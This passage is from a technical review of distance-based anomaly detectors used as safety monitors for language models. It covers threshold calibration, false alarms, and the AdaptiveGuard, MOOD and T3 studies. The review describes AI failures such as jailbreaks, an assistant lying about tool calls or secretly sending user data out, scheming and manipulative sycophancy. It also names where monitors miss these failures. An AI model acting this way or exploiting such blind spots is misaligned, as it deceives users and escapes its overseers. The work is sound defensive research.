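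Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a version with an exact guarantee. For a new response with score s, they compute

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1),

where n is now the number of held-out responses. The detector flags the response if p is at most α, the chosen false positive rate. This amounts to setting the threshold at the k-th smallest held-out score, with

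k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 200 held-out responses and α = 1%, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 198.99, so k is 199 and the threshold is the second-largest score.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new safe scores is equally likely. A new safe response is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so the chance that it scores above the second-largest held-out score is 2/201, or just under 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, so a badly fitting Gaussian may reduce recall but doesn't raise the false positive rate. With fewer than 99 held-out responses, k exceeds n and no finite threshold can guarantee 1%.

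However, the 1% is an average over all the held-out sets that the defender might have drawn, and any one set may be unlucky. Bates and colleagues show that the false positive rate for a particular set follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 200 responses this is Beta(2, 199), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The spread shrinks slowly as the set grows:

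| Held-out responses | Threshold | Standard deviation of the false positive rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | largest score | 0.98 points | 13% |
| 200 | second-largest | 0.70 points | 9% |
| 500 | fifth-largest | 0.44 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | tenth-largest | 0.31 points | 0.5% |

Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 examples the rate may well exceed 1.5%. The chance is about 3%.

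A defender who needs more certainty can choose a stricter threshold. If the threshold is the largest of 230 held-out scores, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is at most 1%, and with 299 scores the chance is 95%. Yu instead uses a general inequality that bounds the excess over the target rate by √(log(2/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 200 responses and δ = 10%, the inequality bounds the rate at 9.7%, while the Beta distribution gives 1.9%. The inequality is loose because it covers every threshold at once, including those near the middle of the distribution, where the uncertainty is greatest. Bates and colleagues derive bounds that also cover every threshold but are much tighter in the tail.

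Exchangeability fails when the held-out responses differ systematically from the safe responses that the detector scores in use. For example, the held-out prompts may come from a public dataset of short English instructions, while real users paste in long contracts or write in Swahili. The operator may also have updated the base model or attached a harmless adapter since calibration. An attacker's prompts are not exchangeable with safe ones either, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, which covers only safe responses. Yu points out that the guarantee also doesn't ensure that the detector will catch anything.

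Responses held out to set the threshold can't be used to estimate the covariance matrix. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that a detector of unfamiliar user requests performed poorly when its covariance matrix was estimated from 60 examples and best when it was estimated from the full dataset. Setting a threshold takes hundreds of responses, while estimating the covariance matrix may take tens of thousands, so most of the data should be used for the matrix.

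### Thresholds taken from the fitting data

Exchangeability also fails if the defender sets the threshold on the same responses used to estimate the mean and covariance, because those responses score lower than new ones. With 20,000 Gaussian embeddings of 4,096 dimensions, the 99th percentile of the scores for the responses used in fitting is about 4,285. New safe responses score 5,150 on average, so the detector would flag nearly all of them.

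*AdaptiveGuard* takes its threshold from the fitting data. It is a guard model built on GPT-2, a small language model, and is meant to recognise new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around safety measures. Its developers fitted separate means for 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in ordinary language, with a shared covariance matrix, and scored each new prompt by its distance to the nearer mean. A plainly worded harmful request should therefore get a low score, and the guard model's classifier is supposed to catch it. The developers had also trained the network on 17,176 jailbreak prompts to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

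One study tested thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the training prompts' scores, using 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks made by ten methods, such as encoding a request in Base64 or translating it into Zulu. The 99th percentile worked best. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks (recall), and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks (precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 96.1%, higher than for the three other detection methods in the comparison. Choosing the best of three thresholds on the test set makes this figure slightly optimistic.

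The precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, a false positive rate of 3.5%, although a 99th-percentile threshold should give about 1%. Part of the difference is probably because the threshold was set on the same prompts used to fit the detector. If GPT-2's 768-dimensional vectors were Gaussian, a threshold set this way on 19,138 prompts would flag nearly 8% of new ones. The actual rate may be lower because the real scores are more spread out, so a small upward shift carries fewer of them over the threshold. The network was also trained on these prompts, and the test prompts may differ from them in length or subject, both of which could raise the rate. The published figures do not separate these effects, but setting the threshold on a few hundred held-out prompts would have corrected for the reuse of the training data.

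*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a similar problem in a robot inspection system. The Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar situations most accurately but was prone to overfitting its calibration set.

### When safe prompts are scarce

A defender with 40 safe prompts cannot locate the top 1% of scores by counting. An alternative is to measure the middle of the distribution and extrapolate. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their own median, and the threshold is

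median + λ × MAD.

For example, if ten safe distances are 50, 52, 53, 55, 56, 58, 60, 61, 63 and 70, their median is 57. The absolute deviations from 57 have a median of 4, so with λ = 4.45 the threshold is 57 + 17.8 = 74.8. A more familiar rule, the mean plus three standard deviations, gives 75.7.

The two rules differ when the calibration set contains a mislabeled example. Suppose the last score is 170 instead of 70 because somebody mistook a jailbreak for a safe prompt. The mean plus three standard deviations rises to 176, so the jailbreak itself would pass as normal. The median and the MAD do not change, so the threshold based on them stays at 74.8.

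The rule's weakness is that it extrapolates to the tail of the score distribution. For Gaussian scores, 4.45 MADs equal three standard deviations, and about 0.13% of safe responses should lie above the threshold. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink more slowly, the same threshold flags 2.3%. Sampling error also raises the false positive rate, to an average of roughly 0.5% when the threshold is set from only 40 Gaussian scores. Obidov and colleagues used this rule with 40 clean prompts, and their detector rejected 3.4% of clean test prompts. A MAD threshold is therefore best treated as provisional until the defender has collected enough safe responses to use a quantile.

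### How many alarms are real

Even a correct 1% threshold can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad and the detector has a recall of 50%. Out of a million responses:

- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 50 of them
- 999,900 are safe, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 50 of the 10,049 alarms are real, or about one in 200. This problem doesn't show up in test sets because they contain so many bad cases. More than half of *AdaptiveGuard*'s test prompts were jailbreaks, and its precision was 96.8%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 3%.

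False alarms are a particular problem for *AdaptiveGuard* because each flagged prompt triggers an update of the guard model through a LoRA adapter. In the update experiments, the guard model reached its best performance on each new attack after a median of two updates. However, those experiments used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so they don't show how the guard model behaves when most flagged prompts are harmless.

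Raising the threshold has limited benefit. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.005%, or one in 20,000 safe responses. Setting that threshold by the conformal rule requires at least 19,999 held-out safe responses, and the higher threshold would almost certainly reduce recall.

Bates and colleagues consider the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which directly controls the share of flagged responses that are false alarms. The procedure sorts the p-values of m responses from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most qi/m, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms. It then flags the i responses with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this share is at most q on average over calibration sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out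 scores. However, with 200 held-out responses, no p-value can be below 1/201. If q = 10% and there are 1,000 new responses, this minimum exceeds qi/m until i reaches 50, so the procedure flags either at least 50 responses or none. It is therefore better suited to detecting a concentrated attack than rare failures.

When failures are rare, it is more practical to use the distance as a filter and send flagged responses to a slower check, such as a guard model or a human reviewer. If that check caught 90% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, 45 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly a third of the alarms would be real. This estimate assumes that safe responses flagged by the distance are no more likely than other safe responses to be flagged by the second check.

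### Judging a whole adapter

A rare failure is hard to recognise from a single response, but a defender can judge an adapter by combining many responses. For example, the defender could send the adapter 200 safe prompts and count the flags. If the adapter does not change the distribution of scores and the false positive rate is exactly 1%, the count follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 2. Seven or more flags would then occur by chance 0.4% of the time.

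That calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold. If the threshold comes from 200 held-out responses, its true false positive rate may be 2% or more, and all 200 tests share that error. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the chance of seven or more flags to about 3.4%, so a test at the 1% level should use a cut-off of nine.

The exact probability that a harmless adapter produces nine or more flags can be calculated by pooling its 200 scores with the 200 held-out scores. The threshold is the second-largest held-out score, so nine or more flags occur only if at least nine of the ten highest scores in the pool belong to the adapter. If the harmless adapter's scores are exchangeable with the held-out scores, every ordering of the pool is equally likely, and the probability is just under 1%. An adapter with a true flag rate of 5% would produce nine or more flags about two-thirds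 of the time.

Counting flags discards most of the information in the scores, and a small shift in many responses may not produce extra flags. Fisher's combination test uses all the p-values by adding up −2 log p, and large totals are evidence of a difference. Bates and colleagues show that the usual version raises too many false alarms here. Any two conformal p-values have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but the effect accumulates over many responses. With three times as many new responses as held-out ones, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. With equal numbers, as in the example, the rate is about 12%. Bates and colleagues provide a corrected version, and collecting more held-out responses also reduces the error.

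Both tests detect any change in the distribution, including changes that a harmless adapter was trained to make. A French translation adapter might have most of its responses flagged and fail either test. It is fairer to compare an adapter's flag count with those of trusted adapters trained for similar tasks. The 200 prompts should also be varied, because paraphrases of one question tend to cross the threshold together, which makes a high count more likely by chance. If a defender screens 1,000 harmless adapters at the 1% level, about ten will fail.

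### When to recalibrate

The threshold is specific to the model, layer, pooling method and source of prompts. Changing the model, layer or pooling method changes the embeddings, so the defender has to refit the mean and covariance as well as the threshold. This includes updates to a guard model that supplies the embeddings, as in *AdaptiveGuard*. If the generation settings change, such as the limit on response length, the defender needs at least a new set of held-out scores.

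A threshold can fail badly on adapters of a different rank. Lelle found this with a detector that uses statistics of adapter weights instead of distances. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters flagged none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and every clean adapter at rank 32, because the statistic grows with rank. Lelle recommends reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and keeping a separate clean baseline for each rank. Distances from safe responses may not depend on rank in the same way, but a defender who judges adapters by their flag counts should check whether they do.

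A change in users is harder to notice, and the simplest warning is a change in the flag rate. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% flags about 100 of every 10,000 safe responses, give or take 10. If the count rises to 150 and stays there, either the safe traffic has changed or somebody is attacking the system, and the defender has to read a sample of the flagged responses to find out which.

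If the flagged responses turn out to be a new but harmless kind, the defender can add examples of it to the data used to estimate the mean and covariance. A few examples may be enough. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations, their detector flagged 7.6% of such conversations, down from 98.4%.

Recalibrating the threshold on unchecked live traffic is risky because undetected attacks can raise it. If the 20 highest scores in a sample of 1,000 recent responses all come from undetected attacks, a new 1% threshold would be set at the tenth-highest score and would miss about half of all similar attacks.

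## The case for distance from safe examples as a general alarm

A guard model learns from labelled examples of harm, so an attacker only has to find a kind of harm that the examples don't cover. Developers can't list every kind in advance, and some failures appear only after release. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife, and in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Examples of safe use are plentiful and easy to sample, so a detector calibrated on them might catch harms that nobody has thought of.

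The alarm also takes little computation. If a guard model already reads every conversation, computing the distance requires no further pass through a model. A guard model with 9 billion parameters performs about 1.8 trillion multiplications to read 200 tokens, and computing the distance in 4,096 dimensions adds about 17 million.

### Rejecting requests unlike the helpful ones

Anthropic researchers tried the idea in 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They relied mainly on training with human preferences to make their model harmless, but suggested that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection could reject strange requests outright or keep a specialised assistant on its subject.

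Crowdworkers had supplied two sets of conversations. In one they asked for help with writing, questions or plans, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. The researchers calibrated on the helpfulness prompts alone and scored new prompts with a variant of the relative distance:

score = D²(v; full covariance) − D²(v; diagonal covariance),

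where v is the prompt's activation vector. Both terms come from the same helpfulness prompts, so the method needs no background corpus. Over the calibration prompts the two terms have the same average, and the difference averages zero. If a vector moves twice as far from the mean in the same direction, both terms quadruple, so a prompt for which they are equal still scores zero. The score therefore responds to unusual combinations of coordinates more than to sheer size. In the earlier example with two coordinates and a correlation of 0.8, the point (1, 1) scores 1.11 − 2 = −0.89 and (1, −1) scores 10 − 2 = 8.

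This variant beat the plain distance at every layer and model size in the experiment. Larger models did better. The middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters gave the best AUROC, about 0.85. If the scores for safe and harmful prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch only about 20% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

Using just 10 harmful prompts improved detection considerably. The researchers copied these prompts until they matched the helpful ones in number, then trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate the two groups. The AUROC rose to 0.94, which means a recall of about 45% under the same assumption. With 10 harmful examples, a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model without any.

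The researchers concede that the distance does worse on this task, but they claim it has the advantage of not depending on the specific harmful content, and could filter other kinds too. They report AUROCs for only one kind of unwelcome prompt, so their results can't show whether that advantage is real.

### Seven kinds of failure held out of training

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues designed a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test this. Harms absent from a guard model's training data are hard to find, because commercial guard models have trained on huge safety datasets and developers soon train on any failure that a benchmark makes public. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a narrow dataset that excluded seven known kinds of failure.

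The guard training set contains 85,164 conversations, with prompts from the Anthropic data described above. A language model wrote the responses with a specified level of harmful intent, and a judge model scored how harmful each response was. Apart from this set, a monitor could use only a general instruction-following dataset and a pretrained model. The pretraining data probably included text about jailbreaks and flattery, but Feng and colleagues argue that most of what models learn about acceptable behaviour comes from later training.

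| Failure | Conversations | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | Complies with a disguised harmful request, such as one written in code |
| Missing-tool deception | 1,458 | Claims that a failed tool call succeeded, or pretends to have a tool it lacks |
| Hidden-tool deception | 1,488 | Secretly makes a harmful tool call, such as emailing the user's data to a third party |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | Writes code with security flaws |
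| Scheming | 1,006 | Plans harm in its visible reasoning while appearing helpful |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully |
| Controlling | 1,499 | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour |

Jailbreaks, insecure code and both kinds of tool deception come with unfamiliar prompts, while for scheming, sycophancy and controlling only the responses are new. A judge model checked samples for leaks of these failures into the guard training data. It found each failure's defining property in at least 92.8% of its test set and in at most 7.8% of the training data, usually less than 3%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to errors by the judge. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so a detector could not succeed on those features alone.

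The distance detector fits a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe training conversation. Its distance D then enters a weighted sum with the guard model's own score:

S = S_guard + λD.

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on harmful conversations of the familiar kind, so the held-out failures had no influence on it. They set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. They also tried perplexity, using a separate model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations, and a combination of both detectors. With Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, recall was as follows:

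| Failure | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity | Guard + distance | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing-tool deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden-tool deception | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
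| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven rows above | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average is higher because it includes an eighth test set of familiar harmful conversations, and every version caught about 91% of those. On the seven unfamiliar failures, the distance raised average recall by 6.8 percentage points and improved it on all seven. Recall rose most on jailbreaks, by 18.4 points. Insecure code and missing-tool deception remained almost undetected, with recall not far above the detector's 1% false-positive rate on safe conversations.

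The distance also helped the five other guard models in the study, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across all six, the published average rose by 2.6 to 7.6 points. In Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model family, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard reached 36.7% with the distance and perplexity added, slightly more than the 36.0% of the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. Adding more guard models did not help. An ensemble of five Gemma guards averaged 37.1%, slightly less than a single one, because their scores were highly correlated.

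The size of the gain depends heavily on how many false alarms a defender accepts. Feng and colleagues compared three false positive rates for Gemma 2 9B. This comparison gives 43.1% for the guard with distance at 1%, rather than the 44.8% above:

| False positive rate | Guard alone | Guard + distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 56.3% |

Distance adds 12.2 points at a 2% false positive rate but only 1.2 points at 0.5%, so it helps least at the low false positive rates that defenders need when failures are rare.

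Developers could instead train guard models on more kinds of harm, and Feng and colleagues tested this. For each of seven failures, they trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on the original data plus the other six failures. Average recall on the failure left out was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the distance. The difference came almost entirely from scheming, where the guard's recall reached 81.6%, and from the two kinds of tool deception, which resemble each other. On the remaining four failures, recall was 52.5% with the more varied training and 52.0% with the distance. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone. These results don't support relying on the distance alone either, and a defender can use both.

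### Where the distance adds recall

To explain the pattern, Feng and colleagues projected the activations of the Qwen2.5 32B guard onto their main principal components. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, so their activations resembled familiar ones and the distance added little. Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and the distance produced much larger relative gains for them.

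Relative gains look large when the guard catches almost nothing. With this model, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% for missing-tool deception. The largest absolute gains were for jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, and scheming, from 24.8% to 43.4%. Distance from the line therefore doesn't predict how many additional failures the detector will catch.

The weighted sum may partly explain why insecure code lies away from the line and still passes. If the guard gives a conversation a very safe score, a moderately large distance can't outweigh it, because λ has to stay small enough to preserve recall on familiar harms. Feng and colleagues also point out that a model's representations can merge distinctions that never mattered in training. Their guard's training data included hardly any code, so little in training required it to represent the difference between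 secure and insecure code. Li, Lu and colleagues base a general objection to feature-based detectors on a similar point.

Perplexity misses tool deception for a different reason. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens are improbable, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Perplexity did better than the distance on sycophantic replies because they contain improbable flattery throughout. But adding perplexity to the distance cut recall on hidden-tool deception from 8.5% to 2.2%, so the combination with the highest average is a poor choice for a defender who worries about tool deception.

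### Harmless Swahili and the limits of recalibration

One objection to a novelty detector is that it will flag harmless novelties. MOOD tests this with 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, and 98.4% with the distance added. With the distance, it flagged 1.8% of conversations with insecure code.

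Feng and colleagues reply that developers can recalibrate after checking such alarms. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, while average recall on misaligned conversations stayed at 44.8%.

It may seem surprising that so few examples are enough. They hardly move the mean, but they add variance in the direction in which Swahili differs from English. If the new examples make up a share p of the calibration set and their common shift has squared distance D², then the squared distance of that shift afterwards is approximately

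D²_new = D² / (1 + pD²).

For example, suppose we add 20 examples to 40,000 and the shift has a squared distance of 10,000. Then p is about 0.0005, and the new squared distance is 10,000/6, or about 1,670. The new squared distance can't exceed 1/p, which is 2,000 here, however large the original was. This is why adding a few examples has the most effect on the most extreme false alarms.

Under the same formula, the repair also lowers the distance of harmful conversations in Swahili, because they have the same shift as harmless ones. Detecting harm in Swahili then depends mostly on the guard model. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it is unclear whether the guard would detect them.

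The repair also does little for other shifts. Suppose harmless Zulu conversations shift the activations as far as Swahili did, and the two shifts have a correlation of 0.5 once each direction is scaled by its spread. In the example above, the 20 Swahili conversations would reduce the squared distance for Zulu by only 21%, from 10,000 to about 7,900, so Zulu would probably need its own examples.

Recalibration works well for frequent, recognisable changes in safe traffic, such as when a company starts serving customers in Kenya, because they cause a jump in the flag rate. It helps much less with rare kinds of safe use. Suppose 1% of safe traffic consists of a thousand unusual kinds, each equally common and nearly always flagged. Together they add almost a percentage point to the false positive rate, but recalibrating for one kind removes only a thousandth of that increase. A reviewer may also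 see too few cases of each kind to recognise it. Some shifts go unnoticed because they bring responses closer to the calibration mean and so raise no alarms, as happened with Ren and colleagues' legal texts.

### Nearest neighbours instead of one Gaussian

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claims for learning only from safe examples. They argue that safe prompts, however varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of an embedding space, and that harmful prompts must leave it to exploit a model's weaknesses. They call this region the typical set, a term from information theory. For a Gaussian in many dimensions, the typical set resembles a hollow shell, because nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the mean. They tested this on 1,024-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 safe instructions, and the distances closely followed the theoretical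 curve.

Their detector, T3, doesn't use Mahalanobis distance. It scores a prompt in three steps:

1. Three sentence encoders, which are models trained to represent a text's meaning as one vector, each produce an embedding of the prompt.
2. For each encoder, T3 compares the prompt with safe reference prompts through their nearest neighbours. It draws a ball around each safe prompt, wide enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and inside how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside it and how many.
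3. This gives 12 numbers. A density model fitted to the same numbers for safe prompts flags combinations that are improbable.

Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction datasets and compared it with guard models, commercial filters and older OOD methods. They describe their main measure as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the figures fit the reverse, the share of harmful prompts missed when it flags 5% of safe ones. One test used 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts and gave a rate of 4.35%. That equals 2 out of 46 and doesn't match any whole number out of 250. Read this way, the results for one version of T3 and for the plain Mahalanobis distance are:

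| Benchmark | T3 AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC | T3 recall | Mahalanobis recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.73 | 98.0% | 3.5% |
| CivilComments | 0.97 | 0.62 | 82.8% | 2.3% |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 0.27 | 82.7% | 0.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.54 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 0.22 | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 0.25 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 0.23 | 12.4% | 0.0% |

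T3 did very well on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. The best competing method, Google's Perspective API, caught 48.3%. But on BeaverTails, T3 caught fewer harmful prompts than the guard model PolyGuard, which caught 27.3%.

At this threshold, Mahalanobis distance caught fewer harmful prompts on every benchmark in the table than the 5% that random flagging would catch. On four of the benchmarks its AUROC was below 0.3, so harmful prompts usually lay closer to the mean than safe ones did. That may be because harmful requests in these benchmarks tend to be short and plainly worded, while safe prompts vary more. If the typical set is a shell around the mean, a point unusually close to the mean is also atypical, so flagging very small distances as well as large ones might catch some of these prompts.

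The distance did better in another demonstration, where Ganguly and colleagues used it to separate 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones. It got an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for Euclidean distance. The large gap between the 0.944 and the benchmark results suggests that performance depends heavily on which safe and harmful texts the researchers compare.

This dependence affects T3's results too. The safe test prompts came from the instruction datasets, while the harmful ones came from each benchmark. On OffensEval, a detector could therefore score well by distinguishing social media posts from instructions, without recognising offensive language. OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe prompts resemble harmful ones and both come from the same benchmark. After fitting on 3,500 of the safe prompts, the two versions of T3 caught 74.8% and 77.8% of the toxic ones while flagging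 5% of safe ones. A small version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, caught 85.2% without flagging more safe ones.

The multilingual results leave a similar question open. T3's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one benchmark, although Ganguly and colleagues describe its training data as English. They don't report how often T3 flags harmless prompts in each language, which is the figure a defender would most want to see after the Swahili result.

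T3 also benefits from seeing many test prompts together, because two of its four kinds of feature depend on a prompt's neighbours in the test batch. A harmful prompt among many similar ones has close neighbours, so the ball around it that reaches them is small and contains few safe prompts. A single harmful prompt in ordinary traffic would have a wider ball, which might include safe prompts and make it look normal. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these features, the share of harmful prompts missed on four benchmarks rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. An alarm that judges one response at a time may perform more like T3 without these features.

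Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, treating the response a human had preferred as safe and the rejected one as harmful. All methods performed close to chance. The preferred responses themselves contained a lot of profanity, and the paired responses were nearly identical in the embedding space. But when its safe examples contained no such harmful material, T3 caught 44 of 46 jailbreaks written to look like innocent study questions. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method depends on careful selection of the safe examples, and they suggest passing borderline cases to a model that can reason about intent.

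The approach assumes that safe use has a stable typical region and that harm lies outside it. The Swahili conversations show how safe use can fall outside this region, and the BeaverTails results suggest that much harm lies inside it.

The argument that distance checks need little computation has better support. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a popular program for running language models, to check partial responses about every 20 words and stop harmful ones midway. On 5,000 prompts, the checks increased total generation time from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds, or 6%. The test used a very small language model, and T3 had to run three additional encoders. A distance computed from hidden states that a guard model has already produced should need far less computation.

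### Results from text, not from adapters

None of these three studies tested a suspect adapter. Their scores depend only on the text, so the results don't show whether an adapter shifts the hidden states of the model it modifies. Such a shift could make detection easier than these figures suggest.

MOOD offers a hint about adapters that misbehave through their text. Feng and colleagues took insecure code from a dataset that other researchers had used to fine-tune models, which then became misaligned well beyond coding. With the distance added, the Gemma guard caught 1.8% of this code. An adapter trained on the same data might produce similar code.

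## The case that unusual is not the same as unsafe

Some unusual responses are harmless, like the Swahili conversations, and some harmful responses are ordinary, like most of the insecure code in Feng and colleagues' benchmark. On the second view of the distance, the detector misjudges both because it measures how unusual a response is rather than how harmful, so better tuning will not remove these errors.

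Bayes' rule shows why. For a response with embedding w,

P(harmful | w) / P(safe | w) = [p(w | harmful) / p(w | safe)] × [P(harmful) / P(safe)].

A detector calibrated on safe examples estimates only p(w | safe), the density of safe responses around w. A low value makes harm more likely only if the density of harmful responses around w is higher. A Swahili recipe is about as improbable among harmful English responses as among the safe English responses used for calibration, so its large distance is little evidence of danger.

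Li and colleagues make the same point about recognising data from another source. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring it by the value itself, with larger values more suspicious, gives 0.921, because values far below 0 are almost certainly familiar. The model that best fits the familiar data is centred at 0. Detection improves as that centre moves left, but someone who has seen only familiar data cannot know which way to move it.

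### When the features do not differ

Training a classifier only rewards features that help tell the training classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier to 95% accuracy on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect photographs of dogs, a class absent from the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features that distinguish a cat from a truck apply equally well to a dog, so the dogs' features were close to the cats'.

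If a network gives two kinds of input the same distribution of features, changing the distance metric cannot help distinguish them. Any score computed from those features has the same distribution for both, so its AUROC is 0.5.

To estimate how common the problem is in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of an unfamiliar collection. The oracle could not fully separate the harder collections, even though it was trained on examples that a real detector would not have in advance. For the largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error (1 minus its AUROC) was still above 5% on objects from classes outside ImageNet.

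Li and colleagues overstate the case when they call this error irreducible, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a distance detects. Suppose two groups have the same mean, but one varies twice as much in every direction. A linear classifier does no better than chance, but Mahalanobis distance separates the groups almost perfectly in hundreds of dimensions. In the published comparisons, though, the best detector without access to unfamiliar data always did worse than the oracle.

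### Directions that matter only in hindsight

Even when the features separate two sources, the difference may lie in a few directions that the detector weights no more heavily than the rest. Suppose safe embeddings have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, and harmful ones differ only by a shift of five standard deviations in one coordinate. A defender who knew which coordinate to check would get an AUROC above 0.999. The shift raises the full squared distance by only 25 on average, but that distance has a standard deviation of about 90 among safe responses, so its AUROC is 0.58. Keeping only 32 coordinates, including the shifted one, would raise the AUROC to about 0.96.

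Li and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the directions with hindsight. They ran principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar features together, then kept whichever number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the distance and the oracle.

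The directions that worked best for detecting one unfamiliar collection of images worked poorly for others. With one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped most in detecting unfamiliar objects made the distance worse at detecting photographs of textures and of wild species. The relative distance is meant to discount irrelevant directions, but it improved detection little or not at all on the vision transformers.

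Li and colleagues also replaced the estimated covariance matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. At each step, the Gaussians fitted the familiar images worse, but detection of unfamiliar objects improved. By contrast, Li, Zhu and colleagues had found that the full covariance matrix clearly helped to detect odd sentences. Both results fit the argument that the right metric depends on what one is trying to detect.

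Defining normality by typicality, as Ganguly and colleagues do, leaves the same choice open. One could test a vector's length or the average of its coordinates, and neither test is correct in general. In a Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every vector has a length close to 64. The mean has length 0, which is extremely atypical, but its coordinate average is perfectly typical. A vector whose coordinates all equal 1 has the usual length of 64, but its average is 64 standard deviations too high.

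Anomaly scores also depend on how finely the data is categorized. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that has learned the frequency of every breed will rate any dog as more anomalous than any cat. Those ratings are useless to someone looking for animals that are neither dogs nor cats. A safety detector calibrated on many kinds of programming question and only a few kinds of recipe could go wrong in the same way.

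### How far the argument reaches

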